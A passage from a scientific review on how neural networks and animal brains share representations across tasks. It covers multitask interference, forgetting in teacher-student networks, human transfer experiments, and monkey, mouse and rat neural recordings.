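Ravi, Musslick and colleagues (2020), in *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask*, tested the trade-off in deep networks for a simulated drone. The drone received a camera image and a GPS location, and could use either one to report a position in the image or a type of object. It could do two of these four tasks at once if they used different inputs and different outputs. For example, it could find where a GPS location was in the image while naming the object the camera showed.

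Suppose the two tasks that use the image rely on the same hidden units, which feed both the position output and the object output. When the drone reports a position from the GPS and names an object from the image at the same time, both outputs are switched on, so the object's position in the image affects the reported GPS location. Separate hidden units for each task prevent this interference, but the network then has to learn to process the image twice.

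Ravi and colleagues varied the proportion of hidden units that tasks shared from 0 to 100 per cent by fixing the connections from the task signals, and trained all the other weights. Greater overlap led to faster learning but more errors when the network did two tasks at once. Some errors remained even with no overlap, so shared units were not the only source of interference.

The researchers then let the network learn its own degree of overlap. They started all the networks with a bias towards sharing and varied the proportion of training spent on two tasks at once from 0 to 90 per cent. More dual-task training slowed learning and made the network's activity for different tasks less alike, especially in later layers. How a network is trained can therefore change what it shares, even when the tasks stay the same.

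*Topological limits to the parallel processing capability of network architectures* (2021) found that even modest reliance on shared representations limits how many tasks a network can do in parallel. Whether this limit matters depends on the environment. Ravi and colleagues built an agent that chose between practising tasks one at a time and practising them together. It chose to practise them one at a time less often as the penalty for doing tasks one after another rose.

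The rat never has to do two of its tasks at once, so this kind of interference does not favour separate representations of running in the corridor and the maze. But it must gallop while searching for an orb, which may favour representing movement and search separately within a task.

### Why similar tasks can cause more forgetting

A network that learns task A and then task B can forget some of task A. Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021) found in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* that this forgetting was worst when the tasks were moderately similar, rather than very different.

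Lee and colleagues defined each task with a fixed "teacher" network, which supplied the correct output for random inputs, and trained a "student" network to match it. Each teacher had one hidden unit and the student had two, enough to learn both tasks perfectly. The student used one set of input weights for both tasks but had a separate readout for each. They measured the similarity V between tasks as the cosine of the angle between the teachers' input weights, so V is 0 for weights at right angles and 1 for identical ones. They measured forgetting as the rise in error on task A after the switch to task B.

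Their equations assume a very large number of inputs and a new random example at every training step. Simulations with 10,000 inputs closely matched the equations. At V = 0, the student forgot nothing at first and relatively little later. At V = 1, it forgot quickly after the switch but then largely recovered. It forgot most at intermediate values of V. Lee and colleagues suggest that a student can easily assign unrelated tasks to different units, but that partly similar tasks are harder to separate.

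This explains why the one-unit network is too simple to predict forgetting. In that network, a larger difference between the targets always causes more forgetting, because the same weight has to change more. A network with a second unit can use that unit for the new task instead, and is most likely to do so when the tasks are clearly different.

Similarity also had opposite effects on early and late learning of task B. When task A was more similar, the shared representation gave the student a faster start. But only students whose tasks were nearly unrelated went on to learn task B fully. The others got stuck, even though they would have learned task B easily from random weights.

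In simulations of much wider networks, Lee and colleagues also varied the similarity between tasks separately for features and readouts. For example, telling odd digits from even ones and telling small digits from large ones can use the same features with different readouts, while counting blue squares and counting red circles need different features but can use the same readout. For a given total similarity, forgetting was worst when features and readouts were about equally similar, an effect that a single score for task overlap would not capture.

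### Experiments that vary overlap in people

In *Multitask learning over shared subspaces* (2021), Menghi, Kacar and Penny found that sharing helped. Their 80 participants saw two pies, each with one to five red slices. They spent 250 trials learning to predict sun or rain from the pies, then another 250 learning to predict heads or tails from the same kind of pies. For half the participants, both tasks depended on the same quantity, either the sum of the two red-slice counts or the difference between them. For the rest, one task depended on the sum and the other on the difference.

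Participants whose tasks shared a quantity either did better on the coin task or showed a positive correlation between their accuracy on the two tasks, depending on the comparison. The correlation is weaker evidence of a benefit, since it could arise if some people discovered the quantity and others never did. A neural network reproduced the transfer only if it had minimal capacity and a training method that protected weights important for the weather task. This fits the suggestion that limited capacity encourages sharing, although limited capacity alone was not enough here.

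Menghi, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of task similarity during representation learning*, expected a similar benefit and found the opposite. Participants predicted whether seeds would grow or die. For one kind of seed, the outcome depended on the amounts of sun and water, and for the other, on the seed's position on a square map. These two tasks alternated unpredictably within 288 training trials. For one group of 27 participants, both tasks used the same rule to combine their two features, while for another 27, one task's rule was the other's rotated by 90 degrees.

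During training, the group with the same rule answered 60 per cent of trials correctly, compared with 67 per cent for the group with different rules, a large effect (d = 0.80). In a later test without feedback, the difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.159). However, the reported statistics imply an effect about half as large (d = 0.39), so the disadvantage may not have disappeared. The groups did about equally well on combinations they had never seen.

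Recordings of the brain's magnetic fields suggest a cause. In the group with the same rule, matching positions in the two tasks produced similar activity during training but dissimilar activity during the test. Shared activity therefore accompanied the worse performance, but the experiment did not manipulate that activity directly.

In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) found that similarity between tasks can both help and hurt performance. Their 305 participants learned where imaginary plants grew on a ring in summer and winter. In task A, each plant's winter location was a fixed angle from its summer location. Task B used new plants, and the angle was either the same as in task A or differed by 30 or 180 degrees. Participants then returned to task A.

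People started task B more accurately when its angle matched task A's or differed by 30 degrees than when it differed by 180 degrees. When they returned to task A, however, people who had the 30-degree change were more likely than those who had the 180-degree change to apply task B's angle by mistake (d = 0.53). Simple networks trained on the same trials showed the same pattern. After a 30-degree change, they represented both tasks in the same subspace and overwrote the old angle. After a 180-degree change, which reverses every winter target relative to its summer location, they represented task B in a subspace orthogonal to task A's and kept the old angle.

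In the 30-degree group, 38 people mostly used the new angle when they returned to task A, and 42 went back to the old one. Those who used the new angle had lost less accuracy at the start of task B (0.06 against 0.21) and were better at predicting a plant's winter location when they had never learned it. They were worse at remembering individual summer locations, so greater effort is unlikely to explain their advantage.

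Holton and colleagues reproduced these differences by changing a network's initial weights. Small weights led to almost complete sharing, with an angle of 0.5 degrees between the two tasks' subspaces, while large ones led to an angle of 75 degrees. In the tree study, small weights led to separation instead. Initial weight scale therefore has no fixed effect on sharing, and the difference between the studies probably lies in their tasks. Rich networks, which start with small weights, learn the structure of the tasks, which was nearly the same for both sets of plants but conflicted for the trees. Lazy networks, which start with large weights, mostly keep the structure of the inputs. Each plant had a separate input, whereas the tree inputs were the same in both contexts.

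### Why the human results differ

Menghi and colleagues suggest that the order of training could explain why the results of their seed experiment differ from Holton and colleagues' results. Someone who learns one task before starting the other can reuse the old rule immediately, and may perform worse as a result only on returning to the old task. Participants in the pie experiment never returned to the weather task, so the experiment could detect the benefit of sharing but not this later drop in performance. When the tasks alternate, interference lowers accuracy throughout training.

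Another explanation is how similar the tasks' inputs were. Menghi and colleagues trained networks on a version of the seed tasks and varied how similarly the two tasks' features entered the network. When the features were unrelated, having the same rule made no difference. When they were partly similar, having the same rule slowed learning, as it had in people. When they were identical, it made learning much faster, because the networks could ignore which task they were doing. The pie tasks are closer to this last case because they used the same pictures throughout.

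The seed experiment also showed both displays on every trial, and participants had to ignore one of them. Someone who had learned a single rule for both could easily apply it to the wrong display, much as the drone's image affected its answer about the GPS location. The pie experiment had no competing display, and its two tasks had different answers (sun or rain, and heads or tails), whereas both seed tasks used "grow" and "die". Separate answers may have made it easier to share the underlying quantity.

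These explanations are compatible, and the experiments differ in too many ways to choose between them. A better test would keep the seeds and rules but independently vary whether the tasks alternate or come one after the other, and whether the irrelevant display appears. If the disadvantage of having the same rule vanished whenever that display was absent, the likely cause would be competition between the displays. If it vanished only when the tasks came one after the other, the likely cause would be the order of training.

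A simulated rat would allow a similar experiment on movement. It could learn to run in two different-looking corridors that reward the same speed, slightly different speeds or very different speeds, either alternating between the corridors or learning one after the other. The researcher could then measure whether the policy layers represent galloping along the same directions in both corridors, and how much the rat's performance in the first corridor drops when it learns the second. If Lee and colleagues' result carries over to movement, the drop should be greatest when the speeds are close enough for the rat to reuse its gallop but different enough that the gallop has to change.

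## Recordings from animals doing related tasks

Brain scans like those in the tree and seed experiments combine signals from many neurons, so they cannot show whether two tasks use the same ones. Researchers who work with animals can record individual neurons, but they reach only hundreds or thousands and can rarely silence a chosen few. Their evidence is therefore mostly about shared directions of activity rather than shared weights.

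### Three tasks made from common parts

Tafazoli and colleagues gave monkeys three tasks using pictures that each blended two shapes and two colours, red and green. In task S1, the monkeys judged shape and answered with an eye movement along one diagonal. In task C2, they judged colour and answered along the other diagonal. Task C1 combined the colour judgement of C2 with the eye movements of S1.

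The researchers recorded from five brain regions. They subtracted each neuron's average activity in each task, then tested in each region whether a decoder trained on one task worked in another.

| Region | Neurons | Colour, between C1 and C2 | Eye movement, between S1 and C1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral prefrontal cortex | 480 | Generalised | Generalised |
| Inferior temporal cortex | 239 | Weaker and later | Generalised |
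| Frontal eye fields | 149 | Weaker and later | Generalised |
| Parietal cortex | 64 | Weaker and later | Generalised |
| Striatum | 149 | Not significant | Generalised |

The eye movements in C1 and C2 were only partly different. Red meant a target on the right in both tasks and green meant one on the left, so a colour decoder could in principle have detected "right" instead of "red". Two checks make this unlikely. Decoders trained on eye movements along one diagonal worked poorly on the other. The colour result also often held when the researchers balanced the movement directions, although this meant including trials on which the monkeys made mistakes.

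The differences between regions are harder to interpret, because a decoder that uses fewer neurons is usually less accurate. The eye-movement decoders generalised despite small samples, but movements may produce stronger signals than colours do.

The eye-movement comparison resembles that of the simulated rat's gallop in the corridor and the maze, since the monkey makes the same movement for a different reason in each task. It is evidence that a given eye movement produces similar activity in two tasks, but the poor decoding between diagonals suggests that not all eye movements share the same activity directions.

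Within a C1 trial, prefrontal activity first carried the colour along the directions shared with C2. About 63 milliseconds later, it carried the eye movement along the directions shared with S1. Stronger colour signals tended to precede stronger movement signals. In C1 the colour signal predicted movement along C1's diagonal but not along C2's, and in C2 the reverse was true. These results are consistent with the brain routing one colour signal to different movements. However, the C1 analysis used only 63 neurons from one monkey, and clearer colours could strengthen both signals without one causing the other.

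### How the monkeys selected the relevant parts

The monkeys were given no cue to indicate which task was in effect. The task changed once a monkey was performing well enough, and the diagonal changed every time. After C1 or S1, the next task could only be C2, and the monkeys did well almost at once. After C2, the next task could be either C1 or S1, so they had to work out from rewards and errors whether colour or shape mattered.

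Tafazoli and colleagues used a decoder to estimate the monkeys' belief about the task. They trained it to distinguish C1 from S1 using prefrontal activity from just before the picture appeared, late in each block, when the monkeys were performing well, and then applied it to the start of C1 blocks. If S1 had been the last task on that diagonal, the decoder identified the task as C1 on 42 per cent of trials at first and 54 per cent by trials 71 to 110. If C1 had been the last task on that diagonal, the initial figure was 67 per cent. During the C2 block in between, the decoder could still identify the earlier task 62 per cent of the time, so prefrontal activity retained some information about it.

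As the belief shifted from S1 to C1, the colour decoder trained on C2 improved from 64 to 69 per cent. The shape decoder trained on S1 fell from 53 to 49 per cent, which is about chance. The eye-movement signal did not change significantly, as one would expect when both tasks use the same movements.

The researchers summarised the change in a compression index:

index = log(distance between red and green / distance between the two shapes),

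where each distance is between the population's responses. The index is 0 when the distances are equal and about 0.7 when the colours are twice as far apart as the shapes. It increased as the monkeys discovered that C1 was in effect, and it was higher when the belief signal was stronger.

These results broadly fit the hypothesis that context selects from a common repertoire, with the belief as the selecting signal. The brain also amplifies the relevant feature and suppresses the other, which suggests how tasks can share directions without much interference. But the changes were only a few percentage points, and the link between belief and the shared colour signal was barely significant (p = 0.048). Nobody manipulated the belief signal, so it may accompany the selection without causing it.

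### One memory for a tone and a decision

In the monkeys, the directions of neural activity shared across tasks carried the same kind of information in each task. In *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations*, Osako, Buschman and Sur (2025) examined whether the same activity could store different kinds of information.

The mice heard two tones, each low or high, with a one-second delay between them. After another one-second delay, a water spout moved within reach. The mice had to lick it if the tones matched and refrain if they differed. They therefore had to remember the first tone during the first delay and an intended response during the second. They were correct on 76 per cent of trials.

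Osako and colleagues recorded 515 neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex and 241 in the posterior parietal cortex. In both regions, a decoder trained to distinguish the tones while the first played also worked while the second played, which is unsurprising because the sounds were the same.

The memory result is more informative. In prefrontal cortex, a decoder trained to identify the first tone during the first delay could predict, during the second delay, whether the mouse would lick. A decoder trained to predict licking during the second delay could also identify the tone during the first. The researchers balanced the trials so that the first tone alone did not predict the response, so the decoder could not succeed just by continuing to detect that tone. The sharing was weaker in parietal cortex. Closer alignment between the two memory directions was associated with better performance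 in prefrontal cortex but not in parietal cortex.

Osako and colleagues conclude that prefrontal cortex has a way of maintaining information regardless of its content, but their decoder may instead have detected whether a mouse expected to lick. The decoder grouped low tones with licking and high tones with not licking. Early in training, the mice heard only pairs that began with a low tone, and they earned water only when the second tone was low too. The researchers suggest that this linked low tones to reward. A low first tone might therefore still have made a mouse slightly expect to lick, and the decoder could have detected that expectation in both delays. Their controls are evidence against the licking movement itself being the cause, but a mouse could expect to lick without moving. Training other mice on all four pairs from the start would remove the early association.

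The researchers also grouped the neurons by their responses and found four clusters in prefrontal cortex and three in parietal cortex. One prefrontal cluster mainly distinguished the tones as they played, and another was active mainly during both memory delays. To test what the clusters do, the researchers trained artificial recurrent networks to reproduce the prefrontal activity. Silencing the tone cluster in these networks impaired performance during the tones, and silencing the memory cluster impaired it during the delays, but this does not show that the clusters have the same roles in mice. In the mice, the researchers used light to inactivate whole regions, which lowered accuracy at nearly every stage but could not separate the effects of individual clusters.

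Most of this reuse was between stages of a single task. The only comparison with another setting was a session in which the mice heard the tones but could not reach the spout. The tone directions carried over to this session, but the memory directions did not. This is consistent with the brain using the memory directions only when it needs them, but it does not show whether the brain would also use them in a different memory task.

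### Learning a task after its parts

Tafazoli and colleagues did not test whether shared activity speeds up learning, and their monkeys had already trained for three and five years. In *Arithmetic value representation for hierarchical behavior composition*, Makino (2022) measured learning directly in mice and artificial agents.

The mice first learned two subtasks. In one, a mouse used a joystick to move an object to the centre of a small arena. In the other, it licked a water spout on an object that stayed in front of it. In the composite task, the spout was on the movable object, so the mouse had to bring the object within reach at the bottom edge of the arena and then lick.

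The mice took two to three months to learn the subtasks, but they generally learned the composite task within one session of up to 60 trials. They did significantly better than mice that started on the composite task without pretraining. Four of the seven pretrained mice completed more than 20 trials correctly in their first session, and the other three did so in their second. The pretrained mice also got faster, from an average of 96 seconds per trial in the first session to 17 seconds in the fifth.

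The mice moved the object towards the bottom edge from early on, rather than taking it to the centre first, as they would have if they had just performed one subtask after the other. But some of their advantage probably came from months of practice with the joystick and the spout, so faster learning alone does not show what the brain reused.

Makino used artificial agents to develop a more specific hypothesis. One network learned the value of each action in the first subtask, Q₁, and another learned the values in the second, Q₂. For the composite task, the agent started from the average,

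Q = (Q₁ + Q₂)/2,

and learned much faster than an agent that started from scratch. Starting from the larger of the two values gave no such benefit. A simple example suggests why. Suppose two actions have values of 0.9 and 0.5 in one subtask, and 0.8 and 0.9 in the other. Their averages are 0.85 and 0.7, so the agent prefers the first action, which is good in both subtasks. The larger values are 0.9 and 0.9, which give it no reason to prefer either.

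Makino then removed the units that encoded the subtasks' values, which were 11 per cent of all units for movement and 14 per cent for licking. The agents learned the composite task more slowly, while removing the same number of other units made no difference. This comes close to the decisive test for the rat, because it removes units with a known role in one task while the agent learns another. But the composite agent reused weights by design, since it consisted of the two subtask networks with their outputs averaged. The test also measured learning speed, not the loss of a particular movement, and Makino did not remove the corresponding neurons in the mice.

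In the mice, Makino imaged neurons across five regions of the cortex and compared the activity of the same neurons in the subtasks and early in the composite task. The analysis found the main directions of activity in the composite task and plotted the activity from both tasks along them, giving two clouds of points. It then estimated the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how much two distributions differ:

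D = (d/n) Σ log(sᵢ/rᵢ) + log(n/(n − 1)).

Here d is the number of directions and n is the number of points sampled from each cloud. For each point i in the subtask cloud, rᵢ is the distance to its nearest neighbour in the same cloud and sᵢ is the distance to its nearest neighbour in the composite cloud. When the clouds overlap completely, the two distances are similar and D is close to 0. With three directions and every sᵢ twice rᵢ, D is about 2.1.

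The clouds overlapped more than they did when Makino shuffled the neurons' labels (p < 0.001), and the same was true in the agents. Unlike centred kernel alignment, this method preserves the identity of each neuron, so it gives better evidence of shared directions. But a few neurons that are highly active in every task would also make the clouds overlap more than in the shuffled data, so the result does not establish that a given direction had the same function in both tasks.

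Makino found more specific evidence in neurons that were most active at two places, the centre of the arena and the bottom edge. In the composite task, reaching the centre no longer earned a reward, so activity there was probably left over from the joystick subtask. An average of the two subtasks' values would produce this pattern. It occurred in 20.7 per cent of the mouse neurons, compared with 16.1 per cent expected by chance. In the agents, the figures were 22.2 and 11.1 per cent. The mouse result supports the averaging hypothesis, but the margin over chance is small.

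Mice that practised the joystick subtask with the object always starting from the same place learned the composite task more slowly than mice that practised with random starting places. Makino attributes this to less varied behaviour, but acknowledges that the fixed start may also have deprived the mice of useful experience of the arena.

### A simulated rat as a model of real ones

A later study of a virtual rodent linked simulation and recordings more directly. In *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours*, Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train a network to imitate the movements of freely moving rats, then compared the network's activity with neural recordings from real rats.

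The network's activity predicted the activity of neurons in the sensorimotor striatum and motor cortex better than any feature of the rats' movements. Aldarondo and colleagues consider this consistent with both regions implementing *inverse dynamics*, or working out the commands that will produce a desired movement. The same movement can require different commands. For example, keeping an arm still takes much more muscle force when it is held out horizontally than when it hangs down.

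Variability within the network also predicted how neural variability differed between behaviours. This fits the *minimal intervention principle* that a good controller corrects only the errors that threaten its goal.

In an *Author Correction*, Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2025) raised their neuron counts from 1,249 to 2,654 in the striatum and from 843 to 1,177 in the motor cortex. A software error had caused brief gaps in the recorded activity of some neurons, so the quality checks wrongly excluded those neurons. The conclusions stayed the same, with similar effect sizes.

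The study covers many behaviours but not several rewarded tasks, so it bears only indirectly on reuse. The network's only goal was to move as the real rat did. It could predict the activity of a rat's neurons during running whether or not the rat's brain controls running in the same way when the rat crosses a gap and when it searches for food. Testing whether the brain does so would require recordings from a rat that runs in two rewarded tasks. Researchers could then fit the relationship between network and neural activity in one task and check whether it holds in the other.

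### Is there more sharing near the muscles?

In the virtual rat that Merel and colleagues trained on four tasks, the policy layers represented shared behaviours more similarly across tasks than the core did. The monkey recordings seem to match this, because the representation of the eye movement generalised in all five regions, while that of colour generalised strongly only in prefrontal cortex.

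The match is loose because the five regions do not form a sequence from core to policy. The lateral prefrontal cortex shared colour best but is far from the muscles, while the striatum, which helps control movement, showed no detectable sharing of colour. Tafazoli and colleagues also suggest that the brain may broadcast the eye-movement signal widely. If so, finding the signal in five regions does not mean that each region reuses a computation of its own.

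The comparison with the core is also limited because the core learned only to predict reward. In Makino's mice, activity related to expected reward carried over from the subtasks to the composite task, whereas in the rat this kind of activity differed between tasks. The difference may come from how much the rewards overlap. Makino's agents combined subtasks successfully only when many of the same situations were valuable in the subtasks and the composite task, and the corridor and maze tasks reward quite different things.

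The primary motor cortex, which sends commands towards the muscles, is a better counterpart to the last policy layer. In *Cortical population activity within a preserved neural manifold underlies multiple motor behaviors*, Gallego, Perich and colleagues (2018) recorded there while monkeys performed either several wrist tasks or two reaching-and-grasping tasks. The activity of single recording units was only weakly correlated between tasks, with averages of 0.15 and 0.11. But the 12 main directions of activity were largely the same. The three smallest principal angles between tasks averaged 8, 11 and 15 degrees, well below the significance thresholds of 31, 39 and 45 degrees. The directions from one task captured 83 per cent as much of another task's variance as that task's own directions did.

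These findings are compatible because each unit's activity combines several population-wide patterns. If a task changes the timing or strength of these patterns, every unit's activity can change while the directions stay the same. However, some of the activity common to the wrist tasks depended only on how far the trial had progressed, so not all of the overlap reflects shared control of movement.

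Tasks that share directions of neural activity may still have different dynamics. Suresh, Goodman and colleagues (2020) found in *Neural population dynamics in motor cortex are different for reach and grasp* that the simple dynamics seen in motor cortex during reaching did not appear during grasping. Amematsro and colleagues' monkeys could also produce the same force with very different activity. Closeness to the muscles may make sharing more likely, but does not guarantee it.

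Damaging a brain region is closer to the silencing experiments in artificial networks than recording from it is. In *The role of motor cortex in motor sequence execution depends on demands*, Mizes, Lindsey and colleagues (2024) trained rats to perform sequences of three movements. In the automatic mode, the rats repeated one highly practised sequence, and in the flexible mode, visual cues specified the order. Damage to motor cortex disrupted the flexible sequences. It also affected the automatic sequence in rats that had learned both modes, but had little effect on it in rats that had learned only the automatic mode. Learning a second task that uses the same movements can therefore change which parts of the brain the first task depends on.

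In rats that had learned both modes, activity in the sensorimotor striatum mainly tracked the details of the movements in both. Damage there altered those details in both modes but disrupted the order of the movements only in the automatic mode. The damage result is a closer parallel to the simulated rat's policy layers than the decoding results are, because it shows the same structure affecting how the animal moves in two settings. But the damage removes the whole region, so the two modes could still depend on different neurons within it.
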